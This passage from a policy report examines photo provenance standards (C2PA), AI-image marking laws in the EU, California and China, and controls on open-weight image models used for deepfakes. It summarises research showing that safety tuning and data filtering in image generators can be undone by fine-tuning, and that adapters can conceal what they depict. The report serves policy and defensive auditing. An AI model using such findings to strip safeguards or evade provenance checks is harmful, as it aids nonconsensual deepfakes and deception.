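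Any ordinary edit changes the file, so the editing program has to update the record and sign it again. Google says that Google Photos does this on mobile devices for pictures that already have a valid record, and that it records simple changes such as cropping as well as the use of AI tools such as Magic Eraser. If every program used on a picture supports the standard, a newspaper editor can see that the photographer cropped it but did not remove anyone from it.

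How far a signature can be trusted also depends on the security of the device that makes it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) notes that signing software on an insecure device cannot verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor. Young and colleagues consider this especially hard to fix on personal computers, whose owners can change any program. Phones are better protected against changes by their owners, and expensive cameras may have secure chips that cheaper ones lack. The report recommends certificates that reflect these differences, so that a checker can treat a signature from a secure device as stronger evidence.

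*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack showed that the Nikon Z6 III could put a valid signature on an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the signing certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking program still reported the image's signature as valid, and another reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, because the standard makes checking for it optional.

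Golaszewski and colleagues found other faults in the standard. Timestamps could be replaced without detection, and some location data fell outside the part of the file that the hash protects. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. The standard's developers can correct these faults, which are in the rules and software. They adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in a January 2026 version but addressed none of the remaining concerns in the next version, in April.

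### Cameras and phones that sign

Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to support C2PA, in October 2023. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, after earlier work by Leica and Nikon. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps. It supports the professional EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and was due to start in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026.

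Phones matter more for eyewitness pictures. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo taken with the Pixel Camera app. The app has the highest security rating that the C2PA programme currently defines. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, each photo's record labels it as a camera capture and uses a separate value for edits made with generative AI.

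Samsung's Galaxy S25, by contrast, adds a record only when someone edits a picture with AI. PetaPixel calls this backward because ordinary photos from the phone have no record, which leaves the owner without proof that they are unaltered.

### What happens to the record online

Many records never reach the viewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip them. Marcos Armstrong (2025) of the Canadian broadcaster CBC reports that records often disappear or fail verification after passing through the system that stores the broadcaster's pictures, even though the newsroom wants to keep the records. Content delivery networks, the servers that send images to readers, often remove records when resizing a picture.

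IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* suggests that surviving records are rare. By July 2026, IPTC's crawler had checked 6,845 images, many of them from news sites, and found a C2PA record in 15, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of these, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. One of the 15 failed verification because the file had been changed after signing, and another because its certificate had expired.

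Social platforms also handle the records inconsistently. In March 2026, a reporter at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them as AI-generated, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Most platforms had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, when the five together labelled 169 of 516 posts.

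Incompatible formats explain some of the failures. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* infers from the March results that LinkedIn reads C2PA records but not ordinary unsigned metadata, while Instagram does the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but recognised C2PA records only from OpenAI, not from Google, whose tools use a different version of the standard.

These audits used AI-generated files, so they are only indirect evidence about camera photographs. A platform that ignores a record from OpenAI will probably ignore one from Canon too. A missing label does not prove that the platform deleted the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. YouTube has a "captured with a camera" label, but it is for videos.

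If a picture loses its record, a watermark in the picture can point to a copy stored in a database. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies (NSA, 2025) describes this method and a second, which finds the record by matching the picture itself. Young and colleagues favour combining a signed record with a watermark, but the platform or viewer still has to look for it.

### What a missing or valid record can prove

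A missing camera signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 5% of the pictures reaching a newsroom are synthetic and none of those is signed. If 0.22% of the real ones are signed, a missing signature raises the chance that a picture is synthetic from 5% to 5.01%. If half of the real ones were signed, the chance would rise to 9.5%. It would reach 84% only if 99% of the real ones were signed.

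If nearly all real pictures were signed, a missing signature would be some evidence that a picture is fake, but it would also cast suspicion on people with old phones and on anyone whose pictures lost their provenance records when uploaded. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can already count against a picture. Young and colleagues want research on how to display these records without discrediting genuine pictures that have none.

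A valid record of a file's history does not show that the scene was genuine. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* gives the example of a signed photograph of a staged scene, which misleads even though its file history is accurate. A false caption can also make an honest photograph misleading. Viewers of a news picture still have to decide whether to trust the photographer and the publisher.

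In an online experiment with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues found that labels showing an image's origin made it seem more credible and increased trust in the news source (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, 2026). This helps an honest newsroom, but a label could also make a staged picture seem more credible.

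### Dismissing genuine photographs as fake

Convincing fakes also help people deny real events. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2018.

On 1 March 2026, during the war in Iran, photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike in Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-affiliated news agency. International outlets including *The Guardian* published the pictures. A user on X then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed that the photos were very likely AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) documents the case. Two specialists consulted for it said the heatmaps did not look like the output of real forensic tools, and one thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated.

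Kouchari responded by posting original and edited versions side by side. The edited pictures were heavily processed but showed the same three people in the same positions. Kouchari wrote that even raw photos and "hundreds of other proofs" would not persuade the accusers, and later deleted the post.

About a week later, an account on X posted a thread attacking a *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran in the same way. The analysis used a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, so the supposed signs of manipulation could have come from the screenshot's compression. The thread had more than 600,000 views.

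A signed record might have helped in both cases. Young and colleagues call a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. A signed record could have linked the edited versions of Kouchari's pictures to a camera file and listed the changes. But people who distrusted the agency might have distrusted its signature too, and few would have seen the record if the platforms did not display it.

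Certification by reconstruction could even have made matters worse. If a generator had produced a close copy of one of the photographs, the tool would not have certified the photograph and would have returned the copy as evidence. Hashmi and colleagues intend such a copy to show only that someone could have generated the picture, but an accuser could present it as proof that the picture was fake.

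In Kouchari's case, better evidence came from Hamid Vakili, another photographer for the same wire service. He had photographed the scene seconds later from a different position, with different victims in the frame.

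## What marking and labelling laws reach

Signed records and watermarks help only if someone adds them. China has required some marking of AI-generated content since September 2025, and the main duties in the European Union and California began on 2 August 2026. These laws suit online services, where one company runs the model and delivers the image. They are harder to apply when one person releases a model, another fine-tunes it, a website shares the result and someone else runs it at home.

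### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who develop a generative system and offer it under their own name, to ensure that its output carries a machine-readable mark and that people can check for it. Deployers, who use such a system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* extends "existing" to things that could plausibly exist, so a convincing picture of an invented flood may count as a deepfake.

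The Act does not prescribe a marking method, but the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 normally requires images to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. It requires both because no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements. Signatories must also offer a free tool that reads their marks and, where feasible, shows whether a result comes from the metadata or the watermark. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so a day later. Signatories can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

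The Code sets no minimum detection rate. It calls for low error rates and for marks that survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as this is technically feasible. Companies must also assess deliberate attempts to remove a mark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on their own tests. The Code lists only alterations to the picture or its marks, not retraining of the model, so a developer could comply with a watermark that ordinary fine-tuning erases.

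A journalist with an unfamiliar picture also needs to know whose watermark reader to try. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to make their readers work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a common interface that sends a query to the right reader, a public "signpost" in the picture that identifies the reader, a shared tool, or something equivalent. A signpost would also reduce the false alarms that build up when someone has to try many readers.

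The transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, and pictures generated before 2 August need no mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### One picture made in two ways

Suppose a European company releases the weights of an image model. A hobbyist trains a realism adapter for it and uploads the adapter to a model host. A start-up combines the model and the adapter in a paid app, and a customer uses the app to make a picture of a flooded metro station. Someone else downloads the same files, makes almost the same picture at home and posts it on a social network as news.

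The company that released the model must mark pictures from its own hosted service, but its duty for the weights is less clear. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude free and open-source models and other components that do not amount to a complete AI system. They only encourage the developers of such models to build in a mark. They do cover a complete system, even one under an open-source licence. A download that includes a text encoder, denoiser, decoder and the program to run them closely resembles a complete system, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether Article 50 applies.

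The hobbyist probably has no marking duty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's system, for example with new training data, and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. But an adapter cannot generate anything without a base model, so it looks more like a component than a system. The hobbyist would come closer to being a provider if they published a ready-to-use program with the adapter inside. Even then, the AI Act counts a system as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude an unpaid hobbyist.

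A model host has no duty under Article 50 if it only stores other people's files, because it is neither a provider nor a deployer. It does have a duty if it offers its own service for generating pictures with those files. For example, the operator of the hosted copy of XLabs AI's realism adapter, which has had about a million paid runs, would need to mark the output if it offered the service in the EU.

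The start-up clearly has to mark the app's pictures. It may use a mark the base developer built in, but it remains responsible for whether that mark complies. Tests of Stable Signature suggest that a watermark in the decoder should survive the hobbyist's adapter, so the start-up might need to add only signed metadata and access to a watermark reader. If the base model has no suitable mark, the start-up must add one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects many companies that build on other developers' models to need those developers' help.

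The app's customer therefore receives a marked picture, while the person at home can make an unmarked one. Neither has to label the picture when acting privately. One example of exempt use in the European Commission's final guidelines is a deepfake that an individual shares on social media in a personal capacity. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines denied this exemption to people who published deepfakes that could affect matters of public interest, which would have included many faked news photographs.

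The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity. If the person at home runs a social media account for profit, they become a deployer and must label the flood picture. Authorities would still have to identify them and show, without a mark, that the picture was synthetic. Someone who assembles an image generator at home is arguably also its provider, since the definition includes individuals and systems built for the developer's own use. But the guidelines' example of such a provider is an organisation, and a regulator would rarely know that the home system existed.

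The social network has no labelling duty under Article 50 if it only distributes content that others made. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Marks can help them do this, but the picture made at home carries no mark.

### What the Code asks of open-weight developers

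The European Commission's Code distinguishes between measures that signatories "will" take and measures they are "encouraged" to take. Developers are encouraged, but not committed, to build a watermark into a model and to provide a reader before they release it. Model developers can sign the Code voluntarily to show that their marks would meet the requirements for companies that build on their models.

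The Code normally requires signatories to prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata marks, but for models and systems under open-source licences, the documentation only has to mention leaving the marks in place as good practice. Signatories must also keep their signing keys secret, except where this is impossible, for example when the software runs on a user's computer. This exception is realistic, because anyone who can open the program may be able to extract its key. They could then sign other files with it, so a signature made this way is weak evidence.

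A mark is also useful only while its reader is available. A company that replaces its reader must make sure the new one recognises old marks. If the company closes without a replacement, the Code requires it to give the reader to the authorities but not to the public. A newsroom could then be unable to check pictures that still carry a working watermark.

The Code allows companies to add detectors that look for traces of generation when a mark is missing, but does not require them. Signatories may limit access to the results to verified experts. The Code's drafters considered such detectors too immature to meet the Act's requirements, which is consistent with the errors that detectors made on unfamiliar generators and online fakes.

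By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the Code of Practice's section for providers and 192 had signed its section for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The provider list includes Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Getty Images and Bria.ai. Among the developers of the main open image models described earlier, only Black Forest Labs had signed. Alibaba, Tencent, Krea and Stability AI were not on the list, nor were Midjourney, xAI, Adobe, Hugging Face and Civitai.

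The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies that do not sign can comply with the law in other ways but may face more requests for information. Article 50 can also apply to providers outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who must mark pictures from hosted services. It is more informative about open weights, where the marking is voluntary and most of the large developers had made no commitment under the Code.

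### California's duties for licensees, hosts and platforms

California's AI Transparency Act applies to fewer providers than Article 50 but more directly to the people who distribute models. The Act, as amended by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), covers anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Since 2 August 2026, these providers have had to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The start-up in the example would have no such duty until its app passed that threshold. It is also unclear how a developer would count people who run downloaded weights without contacting the company.

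The Act, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, requires a covered provider to bind its licensees by contract to keep the system capable of adding the disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This could work for a company that licenses its weights to known business customers, but it would do little about anonymous downloads, because the developer would rarely find out what users had changed.

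From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate sites that offer model weights or source code for download. These sites must not knowingly make available a generative system that does not put the required disclosures in its output. On a broad reading, a host would have to remove any image model it knew produced unmarked pictures. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only systems whose providers are already required to make the disclosures, which would exclude most community fine-tunes. The definition of a generative system does not mention adapters, and an adapter cannot generate content by itself.

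The amendment's wording adds further uncertainty because it defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform". Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. For providers, large platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days would cost $150,000, but the daily rule does not include model hosts. Only public authorities can sue for the penalties, so someone deceived by an unmarked picture could not sue under the Act.

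Large platforms have clearer duties, also from January 2027. A social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine with more than two million monthly users must check for standard provenance data, show users what it finds and let them inspect it. It must not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. These rules address the loss of signed provenance records during uploading, for photographs as well as synthetic images. They would help the app's picture keep its record if the app followed a common standard, but they would not help a platform recognise the unmarked picture from the home computer.

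California will extend marking to real photographs. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must, where feasible, record their maker and model and the time of capture by default. This should eventually increase the share of genuine pictures whose origin can be verified, though older devices will remain in use.

### China's duties for people who post

China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. The measures apply to people who post pictures as well as to services that generate content. These services must add visible labels in many cases and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must explain the user's own labelling duties and keep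 a record for at least six months.

Anyone who posts synthetic content must declare it, and the platform must check the metadata. If the metadata identifies the picture as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If only the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of generation, it labels the picture as suspected synthetic.

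China's rules therefore formally cover images made at home. But a person who wants to deceive will not declare that an image is synthetic, so the platform has to rely on a detector, which may miss images made with realism adapters and wrongly label genuine photographs as suspicious.

The table compares the main duties under the three laws. It leaves out separate rules on harmful content.

| Role | EU | California | China |
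|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who publishes weights | Encouraged to build in a mark; more if the download is a complete system | Must mark if the system has over a million monthly users | No specific duty for weights alone |
| Adapter author | Probably none | Probably none | No specific duty for adapters alone |
| Model host | None for storing files | From 2027, must not knowingly offer systems without the required disclosures | No specific duty for weights |
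| App operator | Must mark pictures and make the marks detectable | Same threshold as for developers | Must add metadata and, in many cases, a visible label |
| Private user | None | None | Must declare synthetic content when posting |
| Platform | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, must find, show and preserve standard provenance data | Must check metadata and label synthetic or suspect content |

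### Why an unlabelled picture may still be synthetic

The best argument for these laws is that they don't have to reach everyone. Using an app is easier than installing a model, so most synthetic pictures probably come from services that a regulator can identify and that can add marks automatically. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, quotes the senator calling the change "the beginning of a quiet revolution", in which more AI-generated files will carry information about their origin. Some deceivers also carelessly leave a visible watermark on a fake, as in some *WildAIGC-Bench* posts.

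The main objection to these laws is that someone who plans to deceive has the strongest reason to avoid a service that marks its pictures. Open weights make such services easy to avoid, and a realism fine-tune makes the resulting pictures more realistic. The laws may therefore work for most synthetic pictures but miss a large share of the harmful ones.

Platforms often fail to label even marked pictures. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, the best platforms left a third of the posts made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools unlabelled. The audit predates the EU and California duties, so it cannot show their effect. These companies are among the most likely to mark their output, so platforms would probably label fewer pictures from open-weight models.

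To see how the gaps combine, suppose a platform receives 9,000 photographs and 1,000 synthetic pictures, 50 of them meant to deceive. Services that mark their output made 90% of the harmless synthetic pictures but only 20% of the deceptive ones, and the platform labels two thirds of the marked pictures.

| Pictures | Total | Marked | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
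| Harmless synthetic | 950 | 855 | 570 | 380 |
| Deceptive synthetic | 50 | 10 | 7 | 43 |

The platform labels more than half of all synthetic pictures, which is useful to anyone who wants to know how an ordinary illustration was made. A viewer who assumes that every unlabelled picture is a photograph will be right about 95.5% of the time, but will mistake 43 of the 50 deceptive pictures for photographs.

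Better labelling by the platform would barely change this. If it labelled every marked picture, it would label three more of the deceptive ones and still leave 40 without a label. A larger gain would require marking more of the pictures people make with open weights, or detecting them without a mark. Until then, a checking tool that finds no mark should say that it found no mark, not that the picture is "not AI-generated".

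## What release terms, model hosts and misuse laws can still control

A picture made at home may carry no mark, but its maker needed a published model, probably downloaded it from one of a few large websites, and may have broken the law by making or sharing the picture. Developers, model hosts and prosecutors can therefore still act. Most of the evidence on how well this works concerns non-consensual sexual images of real people, because that is the abuse developers, hosts and legislators have tried hardest to stop. There is much less evidence about controls on faked news photographs.

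### Safeguards that a developer must add before release

A developer has to filter the training data, tune the model for safety and build in a watermark before publishing the weights. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs' account of releasing the FLUX.2 family, acknowledges that nobody can fully withdraw a model if a weakness is discovered later.

The company removed known abuse material and several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from its training data, then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress abusive sexual images. An outside firm, Cinder, tested versions of the five open models throughout development with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with photographs, and people judged the results. Safety tuning reduced the number of successful attempts by 77% to 98%. The finished models produced less than a tenth as many prohibited images as other popular open-weight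 models, including some from Alibaba and Tencent. The company used these results in deciding to release the weights.

These figures are all relative. A 98% reduction could mean a fall from 50 failures to one in every 100 attempts or in every 1,000, and the company does not report which. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2, so outsiders also cannot check the data filtering.

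The comparison with other models suggests that FLUX.2 added little risk beyond that of models already available. But one developer's precautions do little to reduce the total risk while less protected models remain in circulation, because someone who wants abusive images can use one of those instead.

### Whether safeguards last through fine-tuning

Cinder's tests did not measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects the safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an abuser would need. Research on other models gives some reason for doubt.

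Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a different filter, which removes all pictures of children from the training data so that a model cannot combine children with adult sexual content. The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of these pictures, which would leave millions in the largest training collections. The researchers then trained models on filtered data, using a harmless subject in place of the prohibited images. They concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Fine-tuning could restore a missing subject even after perfect filtering. The filter also made the models worse at ordinary subjects such as playgrounds.

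Creţu and colleagues express the aim of a safeguard as a condition on time:

t₁ + t₂Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to modify the model, t₂ the time needed to generate and check one image, and Q the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success. The developer sets t_max, which could be as long as 20 years. On a closed service, users usually cannot modify the model, so t₁ is zero and the safeguard has to make Q very large. With open weights, the safeguard should make t₁ comparable to the time needed to train a model from scratch, but existing fine-tuning methods take far less time than that.

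Safeguards can also weaken by accident. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took models that researchers had modified to suppress nudity, violence and other harmful content, and fine-tuned them on harmless material. The main test used COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, so it resembled an innocent realism fine-tune. Some of the models then produced more harmful images even though picture quality improved, so a fine-tuner who checked only quality would not have noticed the problem.

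The size of the effect is hard to establish. The researchers define a robustness score as

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in a harmfulness score, so 0.5 should mean no change. On that reading, fine-tuning all the weights made four of eleven safety methods less effective, and training a LoRA adapter did so for only two. But the formula cannot have produced all the published scores. One method started with a harmfulness of 0.2 out of 100 and received a robustness of 1.000, which would require a fall of more than seven points. If 1 actually means no change, nearly every method lost some of its effect.

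Six of the 11 methods held up better under LoRA training than under full fine-tuning, four held up worse and one did equally well. The most stable method scored 0.98 under both, so a safeguard can survive some ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and none used Black Forest Labs' own safeguards. Repeating Cinder's tests on FLUX.2 with Boreal and other harmless adapters would show whether hobbyists unintentionally weaken those safeguards.

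### What a licence can reach

Anyone who wants FLUX.2 [dev], the family's 32-billion-parameter model, has to log in, share contact details and accept a licence and a use policy. The Black Forest Labs model card, *FLUX.2 [dev]*, says the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review, and that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. These measures can work against a company with a public product but are unlikely to affect most people at home, since the model had 223,253 downloads in one month and Black Forest Labs cannot tell from a download what someone does with the files.

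The terms also vary within the FLUX.2 family. Black Forest Labs released the two smallest models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. The company expected these models to be the most widely used on personal computers. They also had the fewest failures in Cinder's tests, which may have made the looser terms easier to justify.

A change to a licence or use policy can quickly affect hosted services. On 31 July 2025, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that its own image generator would stop offering Stability AI's core models on 30 July. People who had copies of the models on their own computers could still run them as before.

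Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts for 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan forum where people request and share sexual deepfakes. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family. That figure depends on how well the detector recognises models, but it suggests that the new policy had little effect on people who already had the files.

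### How many models depicted real people

Two studies counted Civitai models that reproduce real people, using data from shortly before the site banned such models. Hawkins and colleagues used the site's API to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected metadata for 231,252 models, including 221,304 adapters, and counted the adapters flagged "person of interest".

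| | Hawkins and colleagues | Wagner and Cetinic |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | December 2024 | 19 January 2025 |
| Models of real people | 34,439 | 33,804 |
| Share of all adapters | not given | 15.27% |
| Downloads | 14.9 million | not given |
| People identified | not given | 8,243 |

The studies covered the same website at almost the same time, so their totals mostly describe the same models and should not be added together. The slightly lower second figure also does not show a decline.

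To identify the people depicted, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and gave them to three language models, along with tags from the model pages. They kept a result only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. This method can identify only people with a public record, so the count of 8,243 leaves out private individuals.

Hawkins and colleagues also manually examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Among FLUX models, 29% depicted a real person, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion models. The share was 44% among FLUX adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024.

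Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models, the 1,407 who had uploaded more than one accounted for 96% of the total. One user had uploaded 975. Banning repeat uploaders could therefore have greatly reduced the supply on Civitai, at least until they opened new accounts.

### What the hosts changed in 2025

Both large hosts already had rules on real people. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them elsewhere, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images.

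In April 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai had made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. Money was probably not the creators' main motive, since Hawkins and colleagues estimate that tips for all the celebrity models came to about $1,500.

Despite these changes, Civitai lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person. Civitai said that specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish within the week. It also attributed the decision partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404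 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The payment companies set the deadline, though the laws may have influenced them too.

Many uploaders then moved to another host, Tensor.Art. In July, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art was also restricting celebrity and pornographic models under the same pressure. Other users turned to Hugging Face, where they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had banned, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited these models, and the uploads there replaced only part of the old supply, about one for every seven adapters that Wagner and Cetinic had counted on Civitai in January.

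Cui and colleagues collected 4,216 working links to models that forum users had shared, directly or through guides. The descriptions of 1,451 of these models advertised sexual content, and 98.7% of those were available from one archive, which keeps models that other sites have removed. Almost all the models from the archive had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them.

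The researchers started with links that still worked and could not count models that had disappeared, so the 63% figure is not the share of deleted models that survive. None of these studies compared downloads or the number of abusive images before and after Civitai's ban. The evidence shows that determined users can still get many of the models, but not how many casual users gave up when the models disappeared from a popular site's search results.

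Removing models of named people also gives private individuals less protection, because some newer tools can alter a single photograph without an adapter for the person in it. Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the sexual images and videos they found as depicting people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had found a far lower share, but they looked at places that favoured celebrities, so the difference does not reliably measure change over time. Their classifier matched human labels on only 88 of 100 test images.

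### Auditing adapters with misleading descriptions

A host that bans certain models has to recognise them, and uploaders can leave a name or purpose out of the description. Moderators could generate and inspect sample images, but an adapter may respond only to a word the moderators do not know.

*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIA, an audit that checks whether a fine-tuned model was trained on a particular person or character, without generating images. A moderator chooses the subject and supplies a few example pictures. PAIA adds noise to the pictures and compares how the original and fine-tuned models remove it. If the difference suggests training on that subject, PAIA flags the fine-tuned model. It examines the late denoising steps, where the wording of the prompt matters least. PAIA was more than 90% accurate on both the 320 models the researchers trained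 and the 690 they collected from Civitai, and it ran 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods.

PAIA can only look for a subject that a moderator has thought of. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, start with the adapter file instead. If BA is the adapter's correction to a weight matrix and z is the list of numbers that represents a word, the size of the adapter's response to the word is given by

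‖BAz‖² = Σ σⱼ² (vⱼ · z)²

The adapter responds to each input direction vⱼ with strength σⱼ. Words that align with the strongest directions are likely to describe what the adapter learned. The researchers' tool, SCOPE, uses this alignment to search word combinations without generating images. It then runs the most promising prompts with and without the adapter and picks the one that most consistently produces the adapter's own subject. A moderator receives the prompt and the images.

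In a test that paired each adapter with one correct and one incorrect subject, SCOPE was right 98.0% of the time and PAIA 95.1%. These percentages are consistent with two mistakes by SCOPE and five by PAIA across 51 adapters, so the difference could easily be chance. SCOPE's main advantage is that it does not need a list of subjects. All five of PAIA's mistakes would have been false alarms, or about 10% of the incorrect pairings. If that rate held for every name, checking one adapter against the 8,243 people Wagner and Cetinic identified would produce about 800 false matches.

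SCOPE remained effective when the researchers trained adapters specifically to defeat it, missing the subject in only 4% of the adapters that could still depict that subject. But Qiu and colleagues tested only adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which are designed differently from FLUX, and did not measure how long an audit takes. They also warn that an adapter may be harmful even if SCOPE finds nothing.

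This kind of audit would help a host enforce a ban on models of particular people. It would be less useful for realism adapters, because a correct result for Boreal would be something like "ordinary snapshots", which the model card already states.

### Laws on intimate deepfakes and the tools that make them

Laws against particular conduct apply to people using a model at home as well as to companies. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims don't need to know which model produced the image or whether it has a watermark. But prosecutors still have to identify the person responsible, which is difficult on an anonymous forum, and victims can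 request removal only if they know about the image. Cui and colleagues found that pictures of private people rarely left the discussion in which they first appeared, so many victims may never find out.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Regulators can use it against businesses that sell such apps, and it gives app stores and payment companies a clear reason to refuse them. Its effect on adapters is as uncertain as that of the Act's marking duties, because an adapter may not count as an AI system. That uncertainty could matter, since one of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025 was for nudification, with about 363,000 downloads.

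British law has moved from restricting the sharing of abusive synthetic images towards restricting their creation and the tools used to make them. Hawkins and colleagues note that critics of the Online Safety Act objected that it covered the sharing of intimate deepfakes but not their creation. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. An offence like this can make it a crime to keep a model that is already on someone's computer and can't be recalled. The offence depends on what the model was made for, so it would not cover a general-purpose model or an ordinary realism adapter.

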